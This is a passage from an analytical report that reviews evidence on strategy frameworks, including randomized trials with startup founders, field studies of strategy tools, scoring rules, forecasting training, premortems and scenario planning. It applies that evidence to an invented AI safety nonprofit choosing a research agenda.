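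In the follow-up, treated founders reported starting an average of 0.81 new projects since the training, compared with 0.48 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. They were no more likely than the control group to have given up on entrepreneurship. The new projects would be the most useful part of the finding for a research organization, since stopping one project early could free its staff to work on another problem.

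### When the strategy is still open

Unlike the Italian trials, the London trial included established small firms as well as new ones. *Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli and Spina, 2024) analyzed the trial's 261 firms separately and found no clear average effect on revenue (p = .46). Its estimate was slightly negative, while the pooled analysis shows a gain of €12,228 for the same trial. One of several differences between the two analyses is that Novelli and Spina used the logarithm of revenue, which gives much less weight to a few very large earners.

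The training's effect on revenue varied with founders' plans. Before the training, each founder had estimated the probability of making a radical change to the business. Among founders who were certain they would make one, the treatment group had much lower revenue than the control group (p = .003). Among founders whose estimate was one standard deviation below average, treated firms had about 38% more revenue than control firms.

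Novelli and Spina think founders with settled plans used the method to improve details, while those with open plans began to question basic choices. The founders with open plans became less certain about their future revenue and postponed action. Waiting could help them later, but the trial ended after nine months. This explanation is exploratory and needs to be tested in another trial.

The invented nonprofit resembles the founders with open plans, because it has not yet chosen among theory, monitoring, and evaluation infrastructure. If the pattern holds, the method might slow it down at first and make its staff less sure of themselves. Those drawbacks would be worth accepting to avoid two years on the wrong agenda, but a funder that judged the nonprofit on its first nine months could conclude that the training had failed.

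### Theory and testing in Tanzania

The Italian and British trials could not separate the value of having a theory from the value of running tests. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, a trial with 151 agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania. Two groups of entrepreneurs learned to write hypotheses and test them with customers, but only one group first had to build theories of how their businesses would create value. For example, a founder who wants to replace charcoal with bottled gas would ask whether households avoid gas because of its price, because they know too little about it or because nobody delivers it, since each explanation calls for a different business.

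Theory made no visible difference to how many projects founders terminated. Seven ended in the group that learned it and eight in the group that learned only testing. Testing may be what persuades founders to stop, but with only 15 terminations, the trial could have missed a large effect of theory. The theory group made about $1,500 more profit (p = .008). Its advantage in revenue was similar in size but not statistically significant (p = .148). These figures exclude four firms with exceptionally large sales, three of them in the theory group.

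Agarwal and colleagues suggest that theory helped founders see how decisions fit together. Founders who had learned it were about 20 percentage points more likely to change both the core of their business, such as its customers, and its operations, such as its sales channels. The invented nonprofit could miss this kind of connection if it changed its monitoring tool to suit a new kind of AI agent but kept testing the tool against the old kind of attack.

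The Tanzanian trial extends the evidence to a very different economy, but it shares authors with the pooled analysis, as do the London study and the five-year follow-up. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurship and Innovation*, also mentions earlier research in India, which the pooled analysis does not include. A replication by researchers with no stake in the method would now add more than another trial by the same group.

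### Customers answer faster than theorems

Cosimo Cecchini, who took the scientific version of the course, wanted to start a service for people to rent products from one another. His team interviewed about 25 people to test the idea, but he recalls in SDA Bocconi's account that they knew after five interviews it would not work. The company he co-founded now advises other firms on sustainability.

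The nonprofit's monitoring team could similarly predict that at least three of ten AI companies would agree to try a prototype within two months. Suppose, with invented figures, that a useful monitor would pass this test 80% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. If the staff were initially 50% confident that the monitor was useful and it failed the test, their confidence should fall to about 18%. They would then have good reason to stop the project or redesign the monitor before hiring anyone.

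The theorists have nobody to interview. They could predict that they will prove a preliminary result within a year, but they might fail because the problem is hard. If a sound approach would produce the result 30% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, failure should reduce their confidence that their approach is sound only from 50% to about 47%. They would learn very little despite following all four steps. Methodic doubt could still raise their threshold for continuing, so they might drop the project without much evidence against it.

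Coali and colleagues acknowledge such limits. They suggest that reasoning without tests may work better for ideas so new that founders cannot collect evidence on them, and that theorizing about all the possible futures may be too difficult or expensive under extreme uncertainty. Long-run safety theory may face both problems.

The people and the stakes differ too. The Italian founders in the follow-up study spent about 11 hours a week on their projects and had no revenue when they joined, so they had little to lose by stopping. A research team that disbands may lose specialists it cannot easily rehire. Safety researchers already know how to test hypotheses, so training might change their behavior less than it changed the founders'. But people who design careful experiments may never apply the same discipline to choosing an agenda. ARIA's programme director, for example, had not thought of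 stopping his funding competition until a colleague suggested it.

The trials therefore offer more support for using the method on the monitor and the evaluation infrastructure than on the theory. For the theory, staff could still test the assumptions that aren't mathematical, such as whether any AI company would use the result if they proved it.

### How large a trial in AI safety would have to be

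A funder might want to test the method on safety organizations directly. With two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the termination rates in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With the rates from the start-up trials, 29.1% and 38.9%, the formula gives about 360 organizations per group, or 720 in total. The first Milan trial had only about 58 firms per group, and so roughly a 20% chance of detecting an effect of this size, which makes its unclear result on termination unsurprising.

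The required sample would probably be larger, because organizations that attend the same class influence one another. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ measures how similar classmates' outcomes are. With classes of 15 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.7 and the trial would need more than 600 organizations per group. A trial with about 90 organizations per group, before this correction, could detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise in termination from 30% to 50%, and nothing in the start-up trials suggests an effect that big.

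The AI safety field is too small to supply 720 comparable organizations, so a trial would have to randomize projects or proposals. A large funder might collect enough of them over several grant rounds. It could ask a random half of its applicants to write down a theory, a set of predictions and a standard for stopping, then require them to review these every three months. The other half would receive the same money and number of meetings but not the method.

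If colleagues with separate proposals were assigned to different groups, they would probably share what they had learned, which would make the method look less effective than it is. The funder could prevent this by assigning all of an organization's proposals to the same group, but would then need more proposals, for the same reason that classes increase the required sample.

Within two years, such a trial could show whether the method changes which projects researchers stop. Learning whether they stopped the right ones would take longer, and expert ratings of the original proposals may not help much, judging by the consultants in the Italian study. The funder could learn more by paying for a few of the stopped projects, chosen at random, to continue and seeing what they produce.

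## What happens when organizations use strategy tools

In the start-up trials, researchers learned which projects had ended but did not watch the founders decide to end them. Other management researchers watch people work on strategy by sitting in on meetings, and they also interview participants and collect their slides and spreadsheets. They call their field strategy-as-practice because they study strategy as something people do. *Making connections* (Kohtamäki, Whittington and colleagues, 2021) traces the field to an article Whittington published in 1996 and reviews 340 articles from then until August 2020.

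An observer who stays for later meetings can notice when nobody mentions a new plan again, which surveys miss.

### Lists that nobody used

In a SWOT analysis, people list an organization's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. *SWOT Analysis* (Hill and Westbrook, 1997) reviewed how consultants used the method in a planning scheme of the UK's Department of Trade and Industry. More than 20 of the 50 companies reviewed had used a SWOT, with help from 14 consulting firms. The lists contained over 40 factors on average, and many descriptions were too general to mean much. Nobody ranked the factors, checked whether they were true, or used the lists in the later stages of making strategy.

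The format may partly explain this. A group can finish a SWOT without disagreeing about anything, because anyone can add a factor and no one has to remove one. The invented nonprofit could write down "strong mathematicians" and "rapid progress in AI" and be no closer to choosing among theory, monitoring, and evaluation infrastructure. Still, Hill and Westbrook's finding covers only about two dozen companies, and some managers may have learned something from discussing the list as they wrote it, even if they never opened it again.

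### Why people choose a tool and what they do with it

*Strategy tools-in-use* (Jarzabkowski and Kaplan, 2015) argues that the affordances of strategy tools and the aims of their users together shape which tools people select, how they apply them and what comes of it. Affordances are the uses that a tool makes easy or difficult. For example, a chart with two axes makes it easy to compare projects on two qualities and awkward to bring up a third. Users' aims may differ too. A senior manager may want to present a strategy in a good light, a middle manager may want to influence the people above, and a consultant may want to show expertise.

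People mostly choose tools they already know. Jarzabkowski and Kaplan found little evidence that managers switch tools when their environment becomes more uncertain. They suggest that managers use the first familiar tool that seems to fit, and that a tool is more likely to become widely used if the chief executive supports it. If safety organizations behave the same way, a former grantmaker will propose importance and tractability scoring and an engineer will propose fault tree analysis, whatever the problem is. An organization's use of a framework is therefore weak evidence that the framework suits it.

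Users then change the tool. Jarzabkowski and Kaplan cite research on multinationals whose managers followed a portfolio-planning method exactly and ended up with hundreds of items to plot, which many of them found unhelpful. More experienced managers adapted the method and got more out of it. The organization theorist James March argued that such tools are least reliable when the environment is uncertain, causes are complex and preferences are unclear, all of which are true for AI safety organizations. Jarzabkowski and Kaplan, however, expect people in these conditions to adapt their tools, and not necessarily to make more mistakes. That may be true of people who want the best answer, but people who already have a favorite answer can just as easily adapt a tool to support it.

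Jarzabkowski and Kaplan also want researchers to study outcomes besides an organization's performance, such as whether a tool led people to explore new possibilities, allowed a project to move forward, satisfied whoever commissioned the work or brought disagreements into the open. They include whether it helped a manager look competent or win approval for a preferred strategy. They want this wider view because performance often becomes clear only years later, and even then it is hard to trace to a tool. Celebrated successes are rare. One is Shell's anticipation of the 1970s oil embargo, which admirers of scenario planning credit to that method. Another is the drug company Merck's success with a method for valuing research options, which scholars have questioned.

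This reason applies even more strongly to safety organizations, but only some of these outcomes are evidence about decision quality. A tool will probably improve the choice if it brings up an option that the staff had missed, but making the presenter look competent may leave the choice unchanged or make it worse.

### A shared language that exposes disagreement

The best-documented company in this research is CommCorp, a pseudonym for a large telecommunications equipment maker. Kaplan and Orlikowski (2013), in *Temporal Work in Strategy Making*, followed its technology strategy group for eight months in 2002, after the market for optical equipment had crashed. They tracked five projects, observed 34 formal meetings and held 91 interviews. The managers faced something close to deep uncertainty. Their estimates of the future market for optical switches ranged from millions of dollars to several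 billion, and the director of engineering thought accurate forecasting was practically impossible.

Jarzabkowski and Kaplan illustrate their account with an episode from this fieldwork. A newly promoted manager, "Chris", proposed reviewing the group's projects with a chart he knew well, which staff called the bubble chart. Its designers meant it to show how much each project would change the company's products and production processes. Chris replaced these axes with product reach and market reach, because projects could no longer go ahead without a case that customers would buy the result. At a senior meeting, executives argued over the axes and proposed others, including risk and return, technology reach and investment size. Some wanted axes that would favor their own projects, while others had different views of the market. They postponed the discussion and made no decision about the portfolio.

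Although the chart failed by the usual standard, it gave CommCorp's engineers and marketers something specific to disagree about. The executives left with a clearer idea of where each of them stood, and they agreed that they needed to compare projects by risk and reward over both the short and the long term. Spee and Jarzabkowski (2009) describe strategy tools as possible "boundary objects", which people from different groups can all work with even though they see them differently.

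The invented nonprofit could gain the same benefit from a scoring table. Suppose a theorist gives the monitoring tool 2 out of 5 for importance and an engineer gives it 5. If they explain their scores, they may find that they agree about the tool but disagree about whether dangerous AI systems will act openly enough for a monitor to catch them. The staff could then discuss that question directly. They would lose this benefit if they just averaged the scores to 3.5.

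Sometimes most of the value comes from the conversation around a tool. *The Process Affordances of Strategy Toolmaking when Addressing Wicked Problems* (Burke and Wolf, 2020) studies "ZCorp", a construction and engineering group that ran long partnerships with schools and hospitals, many of which were going badly. Over three and a half years, the researchers spent about 37 days on site, observed 27 formal meetings and conducted 66 interviews. A director had written an eight-slide model of good partnership, but managers adopted it only sporadically, and one complained about its "fluff". The director then brought senior colleagues together to rebuild it over four meetings totalling just under eight hours.

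As the model grew to 17 pages, the managers kept digressing to other problems. They learned that partner companies were not supplying key information, and two directors agreed to work on inconsistencies in the company's systems. None of this changed the model. The managers also concluded that the money the company spent on community projects to build goodwill was doing harm and should go toward better service. Burke and Wolf count such discoveries as the main value of the exercise. However, much of this value is what managers learned or agreed in a meeting, which does not guarantee that any partnership improved. Eight hours of discussion without building a model might have brought out the same problems.

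### A weapon in internal politics

The argument over CommCorp's axes was partly about which projects to pursue. The head of technology strategy, for example, used the chart to try to convince colleagues that they had too few "Hail Mary" projects (radical innovations). *Framing Contests* (Kaplan, 2008) describes how managers at the company competed to get everyone to use their own view of the market. An earlier working paper, *Using Strategy Tools in Practice*, concludes from observation inside one firm that the search for objectivity through tools is itself political.

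Slides were useful in these contests. Kaplan (2011), in *Strategy and PowerPoint*, found that they helped people at CommCorp work out ideas together, because anyone could revise or recombine them during the discussion. People also used them to draw the boundaries of a strategy, which Kaplan calls cartography. Whoever owned the document could exclude an idea by leaving out its slide, or leave a person out of the discussion. Managers came to treat slides as the work itself. Monocle's *Are we too reliant on PowerPoint?* quotes Kaplan as saying that they asked colleagues for a slide when they wanted an analysis, and disagreed with "charts" when they disagreed with an idea.

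All of this evidence comes from the same fieldwork at one company during a crisis, so these works do not independently confirm one another. *The Power of PowerPoint* (Knight, Paroutis and Heracleous, 2018) provides some outside support from two consulting engagements, where slides prompted conversations that led people to revise their view of the strategy. According to a summary of the paper, the people who make and edit the slides also strongly influence a strategy's direction.

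Managers can use numbers to make a controversial decision acceptable. Jarzabkowski and Kaplan cite a study of health care boards in which managers tied such a decision to measures that reflected values the organization already held. This made the decision look consistent and transparent, and it weakened the opponents. People can also stop a tool from working. In another case they cite, a senior team working through scenarios became so worried about what some futures would mean for them personally that the exercise collapsed, which suited the members who would have lost out under the proposed strategy.

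Jarzabkowski and Kaplan argue that researchers should not treat such behavior as misuse, since people use tools partly to justify positions. This is a fair description, and politics does not always make a decision worse, because rival advocates have a motive to find the flaws in each other's cases. But a safety organization needs to know whether the winning position was right. At the invented nonprofit, a theorist who scores the theory project has her own job at stake. Whoever chooses the table's criteria has even more influence than the people who score the projects. Including "results within a year" would almost rule out the theory project before anyone rates it, and including "value if it succeeds completely" would put the monitor at a serious disadvantage. The staff could limit the effect of self-interest by agreeing on criteria before the teams write their proposals, and by asking someone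 with no stake in the result to edit the final document.

### A display for funders

Organizations also use frameworks to impress outsiders. Jarzabkowski and Kaplan note that tools can help people feel rational and appear rational to others, and that numbers are especially good for this. A nonprofit that depends on a few funders has an obvious reason to write a theory of change, whether or not it intends to follow it.

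None of these field studies followed a nonprofit that wrote a plan because a funder required it, and the nearest evidence comes from companies. *On the risk of studying practices in isolation* (Jarzabkowski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2016) cites research showing that firms sometimes deliberately separate what they say they do from what they do. The two can also differ greatly without a plan to deceive, as they did at ZCorp. The company won contracts by bidding, much as a nonprofit applies for grants, and its managers admitted in one meeting that "we haven't followed through on bid promises".

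A plan written for display can still be useful, since it may bring in the money that keeps a good team together. A public plan can also put pressure on the people who wrote it, as Anthropic hopes its safety roadmap will. But persuading a funder and guiding a decision can conflict when one document has to do both. The invented nonprofit's staff need to know that the monitor might miss a careful attacker and that two colleagues think the whole approach is mistaken, but they have reasons to leave both points out of a grant application. They could record these doubts in a separate internal version. A funder could also ask applicants which options they rejected and why. An applicant could make up an answer, but one that had compared its options would find the question easy.

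### Does this research show that tools help?

The main criticism of strategy-as-practice research is that it seldom measures results. Jarzabkowski and Kaplan themselves say that research on the outcomes of using tools is largely absent, and name a laboratory experiment as the exception. They present the bubble chart episode only as an illustration, because the researchers at CommCorp had not set out to study tools. The field's variety may make the problem worse. Kohtamäki and colleagues mostly welcome that variety, but they cite another scholar's warning that it could prevent studies from building on one another.

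Even when these researchers do connect behavior to outcomes, the evidence is thin. Kaplan and Orlikowski found that CommCorp's projects departed further from existing strategy when managers worked harder at rethinking the company's past, its current problems and its possible futures. The finding rests on five projects, and the researchers rated how hard each group had worked when they already knew what it had decided. They also measured how much a strategy changed, not whether it was any good.

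Jarzabkowski, Kaplan and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to look for the effect of a tool on its own, because results depend on which practice an organization adopts, who introduces it and how people carry it out. In one experiment they cite, Indian factories adopted standard management practices on the advice of prestigious international consultants. The same practices might have been less successful if local middle managers had recommended them. If so, a researcher who credited the practices alone would overstate their effect, because some of it came from the consultants' reputation.

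The effect of a framework clearly depends partly on who uses it, which is a good reason to be careful about copying another organization's framework. Researchers can still measure average effects, as the start-up trials did. In all four trials, founders who learned the scientific method stopped more projects, so a method can change many different users' decisions in the same direction. Researchers could test how much the people involved matter by randomly varying who introduces a framework as well as whether people receive one.

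### Signs that a framework is changing decisions

An organization can't wait for those trials, but it can check whether its own framework does anything. These signs follow from the ways in which tools failed or succeeded in the field studies:

| Sign | In the invented nonprofit | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An option disappears | The theory project ends, and nobody restarts it under another name | The staff may have been about to drop it anyway |
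| People or money move | Three researchers change agendas, and the computing budget follows them | A funder's wishes may have caused the move |
| Someone influential loses | The director's favorite comes last, and the director accepts the result | The director may have cared less than people thought |
| The criteria survive the scores | Nobody adds a new column after seeing who won | The author may have chosen the columns to suit a favorite |
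| People return to the output | Staff check the table when a new proposal arrives six months later | They may cite it only when it supports them |

One of the five projects at CommCorp clearly removed an option. It led the group to stop developing a new optical switch, which had been among its most central activities. Kaplan and Orlikowski attribute such choices to how managers reworked their story about the company, so the decision is not evidence that any particular chart helped. The SWOT lists would fail the last test in the table, because nobody used them again.

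Everyday documents may be better evidence of an organization's priorities than its written strategy. *Making Strategy Out of Everyday Tools* (Corbett-Etchevers and Parmentier-Cajaiba, 2022) compares a cement multinational with a young biopesticide company and traces how staff turned ordinary work tools into strategy tools. A research nonprofit's equivalent might be the sheet on which teams book computing time. If the strategy prioritizes monitoring but the theorists' experiments still get most of the bookings, the strategy has not yet changed much.

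The nonprofit could learn more by recording opinions as it goes. Before anyone fills in the scoring table, each person would privately write down how to divide the twelve researchers among the three agendas. They would do so again after seeing the scores, and the organization would record the final decision after the discussion. The number of researchers who move between two of these points is half the sum of the changes, ignoring whether each is up or down. These figures are invented:

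| Stage | Theory | Monitoring | Evaluation infrastructure | Researchers moved since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before scoring | 5 | 4 | 3 | |
| Average after seeing the scores | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Final decision | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 |

Here the scores alone did little to change the staff's views, which shifted mostly during the discussion. But the table may have started the argument that changed their minds, as the bubble chart did at CommCorp, so skipping it next time could be a mistake. Writing down which argument persuaded each person would help the staff tell whether the table contributed.

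If the framework doesn't change a decision, it may have confirmed a sound choice. But if it never changes an option, a budget or anyone's opinion over five or six decisions, the staff would have good reason to stop spending time on it. They could get better evidence from smaller choices, such as which experiments to run each month, by tossing a coin to decide whether to use the framework and then comparing how often they changed their initial plan with and without it.

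## Experiments on techniques for judging options

Most strategy frameworks combine a few simpler techniques, such as scoring options, arguing against a favorite or imagining how a plan could fail. Psychologists can test these one at a time, which the start-up trials and field studies did not do. Researchers have checked scoring rules and forecasting training against what later happened. But for exercises that ask people to imagine failures or alternative futures, they have mostly measured how confident people felt or how many problems they listed. People can become less confident or list more problems without choosing better.

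### Scoring rules and overall impressions

Suppose two managers have the same test results, interview ratings and work samples for a group of job applicants. One adds up each applicant's scores by a fixed rule, while the other studies the file and forms an overall impression. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 17 studies that compared these two methods. The studies contained 25 separate samples of workers or students. These are the average correlations between the predictions and what happened:

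| Outcome | Fixed rule | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and potential for promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The judges knew the jobs and organizations well, and many had more information than the rule used. Kuncel and colleagues think the judges lost accuracy mainly because they were inconsistent. A judge may weigh the interview heavily for one applicant and test scores heavily for the next, and these shifts usually add more error than insight. Earlier research found that even a formula built from a judge's own average weights predicts better than the judge does.

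Researchers had chosen the weights for some of the rules to best fit the people in the sample, which gave those rules an unfair advantage. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and under their strictest correction the rule no longer did better than overall judgment on two of the five outcomes. But in eight samples the rule gave every score equal weight, so there were no weights to fit. It beat overall judgment in all eight, with an unweighted average correlation of about 0.33 compared with 0.23. An organization with no past data could use a rule like this.

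The advantage of rules is not always large. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed studies of human health and behavior and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Rules were substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

These studies tested how to combine information that was already known to be useful. Employers have decades of evidence that certain tests predict job performance, but nobody has comparable evidence that ratings of importance and tractability predict which safety research succeeds. A fixed rule would make the invented nonprofit judge its three proposals consistently, but that would help little if the criteria are wrong.

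Kuncel and colleagues answer a related objection, that a formula goes out of date when circumstances change. They argue that a formula keeps most of its accuracy unless a quality that used to count in an option's favor begins to count against it, and they say researchers have never observed such a reversal in hiring. A reversal seems more likely in AI safety. Working well on today's models is a reasonable point in a project's favor, but it could count against the project if the next models work differently.

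### Rating each quality before discussing the whole

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony adapted the lessons of hiring research to strategy. They worry that people form an impression of an option within minutes and then interpret later facts to fit it. Their procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, delays that impression:

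1. The decision makers list a handful of qualities that the choice depends on. If one of them could settle the matter alone, such as whether a technology will work at all, they assess it first.
2. Staff collect evidence on each quality and rate it separately. They ignore the other qualities, and also ignore how much this one matters to the final decision.
3. For decisions that recur, they rate by comparison with known cases. A venture capital firm, for example, can ask whether a founder's technical skills match those of the very best founders it has met.
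4. At the meeting, members take one quality at a time. They consider the proposed rating individually, then as a group, and accept or change it. Nobody comments on the option as a whole.
5. Once all the ratings are on display, the members discuss the option as a whole and vote.

The last step departs from the hiring studies, in which a fixed rule did better than overall judgment. Kahneman and his colleagues advise against fixed weights because executives reject them as mechanical, and because experienced people may notice how the qualities interact. They also have some evidence that intuition helps when used late in the process. In 1956 Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers score recruits on six separate traits. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the interviewers' general impressions. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining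 it with the average worked best.

There is much less direct evidence on strategy. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol said it saved time and led to clearly better decisions on several investments, but Kahneman and his colleagues expected measurable effects to take years to appear. The case for using the full protocol to choose a research agenda therefore rests mainly on its plausibility and its success in hiring.

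There is a firmer, statistical reason to have people write down their ratings before they talk. Suppose each person's rating is typically wrong by 1 point, in a random direction. If *k* people rate an option and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is:

√[(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k]

If four people rate independently, their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), and averaging their ratings reduces the typical error to 0.5 times that of one person. If they talk first and influence one another until *r* is 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.79 times. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares, and colleagues at one nonprofit may share several even before they talk.

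### Forecasting training

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran forecasting tournaments on world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a large randomized experiment from the first two years. Some volunteers received about 45 minutes of training, in either probability or scenarios, and others received none. Probability training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to consider more possible futures and use decision trees.

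The volunteers then estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − p)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.02 if right and 1.62 if wrong, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. These were the average scores in the first year for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

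| Working arrangement | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, but shown other people's forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

For people working alone, probability training lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.36, roughly the difference between always giving the right answer a 55% chance and always giving it 58%. The gain was small, but the training took less than an hour and the gain lasted for months. Over the first year, both kinds of training beat no training, and probability training did best.

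A later analysis of all four years, limited to people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, found a gain of 6% to 12% from probability training each year. In this group, the two kinds of training did equally well in the first year. Trained forecasters did best when they reported comparing a question with similar past events. Such comparisons may be the most useful part of the course, although forecasters chose when to use them.

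Working in a team helped more than training did. Team members shared news articles and explained their reasoning, and people who commented more were more accurate. This is compatible with writing down ratings first, since a group can make private estimates and then discuss them. Mellers and colleagues did not compare that order with open discussion from the start.

The largest difference came from selecting people. In the second year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into teams of their own. Their average score in the middle weeks was 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.39 for untrained people working alone. The researchers did not randomize this comparison, but the best forecasters stayed far ahead on new questions, so their earlier success was not just luck. An organization may gain more from learning which of its staff forecast well than from training everyone.

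### Assigned critics

A group can also appoint someone to argue against its preferred plan. In devil's advocacy, the critic attacks the plan and its assumptions but does not have to offer an alternative plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions and the group debates the two.

Researchers usually compare devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with an "expert" approach, in which specialists give people an analysis and proposals. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), participants read about a company, received one of the three treatments in writing or on video, and produced strategies for the company. Earlier studies had given conflicting results. Valacich and Schwenk later summarized more than 20 years of research, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, as showing that both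 methods improve group performance over the expert approach.

This is better evidence than a change in confidence. But no company carries out the recommendations from a case exercise, so researchers cannot check them against later results as they can with a forecast. The comparison also shows only that criticism helps people who would otherwise rely on an expert's proposal. The staff of the invented nonprofit already have three rival proposals, each with its own supporters, so they may get much of the benefit of criticism without appointing a critic.

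A critic might still help them pool what they know. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams often fail to bring out information that only one member has. At the nonprofit, one engineer might know that a large AI company is building its own monitor, and another that a second company has nobody to read the alerts. Each might think the problem too small to mention. A critic who asked everyone for the best reason not to build the monitor could bring out both facts.

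### Imagining that the plan has failed

The premortem gets everyone to criticize a plan at once. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the usual steps, which come from the psychologist Gary Klein. A leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

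Klein has written that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins traces this figure to a 1989 experiment in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened listed about 30% more reasons than people who imagined that it might. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were any good.

The best-known test of the premortem itself, by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins in 2010, measured confidence. According to Collins, 178 students assessed a university's lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then devised solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

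Newer experiments confirm that premortems lower confidence but raise doubts about whether this is useful. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that a premortem lowered 53 students' confidence in a computer security plan more than an unrelated task did. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, pursuing health goals or solving word puzzles. The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame their imagined failures on things they could not control, such as luck or the weather, and they did no more than the other groups to improve their results.

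Earlier researchers had reported that a similar exercise, in which students listed reasons they might do badly on an exam, made them less overconfident about it. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) failed to replicate this result.

Lowering people's confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident. Suppose a team gives its plan a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 60%. If a premortem lowers the estimate to 70%, the team's expected Brier score improves from 0.66 to 0.50. But if the true chance is 90%, the same drop worsens the expected score from 0.18 to 0.26. An experiment that measures only the drop in confidence cannot distinguish these two cases.

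Two experiments used more useful measures. In one, which Collins also describes, Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to small teams. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges rated each risk without knowing which method the team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at identifying the surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. This comparison with real events is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring accuracy.

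The other experiment, from Peabody's master's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017), measured the performance of 52 army cadets working in teams on six timed field exercises. Teams committed fewer fouls with a premortem than with a standard military review, and took no longer. Peabody also compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. One experiment found no clear difference in how many reasons or solutions people produced, while another found that the premortem produced more reasons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from spending time thinking about failure, whatever the exact instructions.

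In all these tests, people examined an existing plan. Nobody used premortems to choose among several plans, which is what the nonprofit needs to do. Its staff should hold a premortem for each of the three proposals, because if they held one only for the leading proposal, they would list many problems with it and none with the other two.

### Scenario exercises

In scenario planning, people describe several possible futures and judge their options in each. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied the method at workshops where US transport agencies were considering real investments for the next 30 years, such as highways, ports and rail lines. The participants were executives, planners and other specialists.

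The experts first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the types of organization across groups. Each group spent the morning discussing its scenario and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon everyone saw the results for all the scenarios, then answered the original questions again.

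At a state transport department, 55% of the judgments changed in some way, and the share of investments that the experts favored fell from about 80% to 73%. At an ocean port, about 70% of the judgments changed. Average confidence barely changed at either site, whereas it had fallen in one earlier experiment with students and risen in another.

The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice. Some experts would probably have changed their answers even without the scenarios if asked twice within a week. The port's questionnaire also offered more levels of confidence, which gave people more ways to change their answers, so the higher figure there does not mean the scenarios had more influence.

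The direction of the changes gives Phadnis and colleagues stronger evidence. After working with a single scenario, experts became more favorable to an investment if they had found it useful in that scenario, and less favorable if they had not. Scenarios therefore seem able to change expert opinion, which is also a danger. If the invented nonprofit's staff spent a morning on one vivid future in which AI agents attack power grids, they might end up favoring the monitor even if that future was unlikely. After seeing several scenarios, the experts preferred more flexible investments, which is sensible if nobody knows which future will arrive.

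None of this measures whether the experts became more accurate, and nobody will know for decades which investments were wise. Experiments with artificial problems can measure decisions against a standard, but their results are mixed. In one experiment, participants forecast a product's sales and decided how much to produce. Those who received best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They tended to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discount the other.

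Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, gave people either scenarios or forecasts and asked them to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. People given scenarios chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures more often than people given forecasts did. Such a strategy can still do worse than another in the future that occurs. A later section explains how analysts use formal models to search for strategies of this kind.

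### What carries over to choosing an agenda

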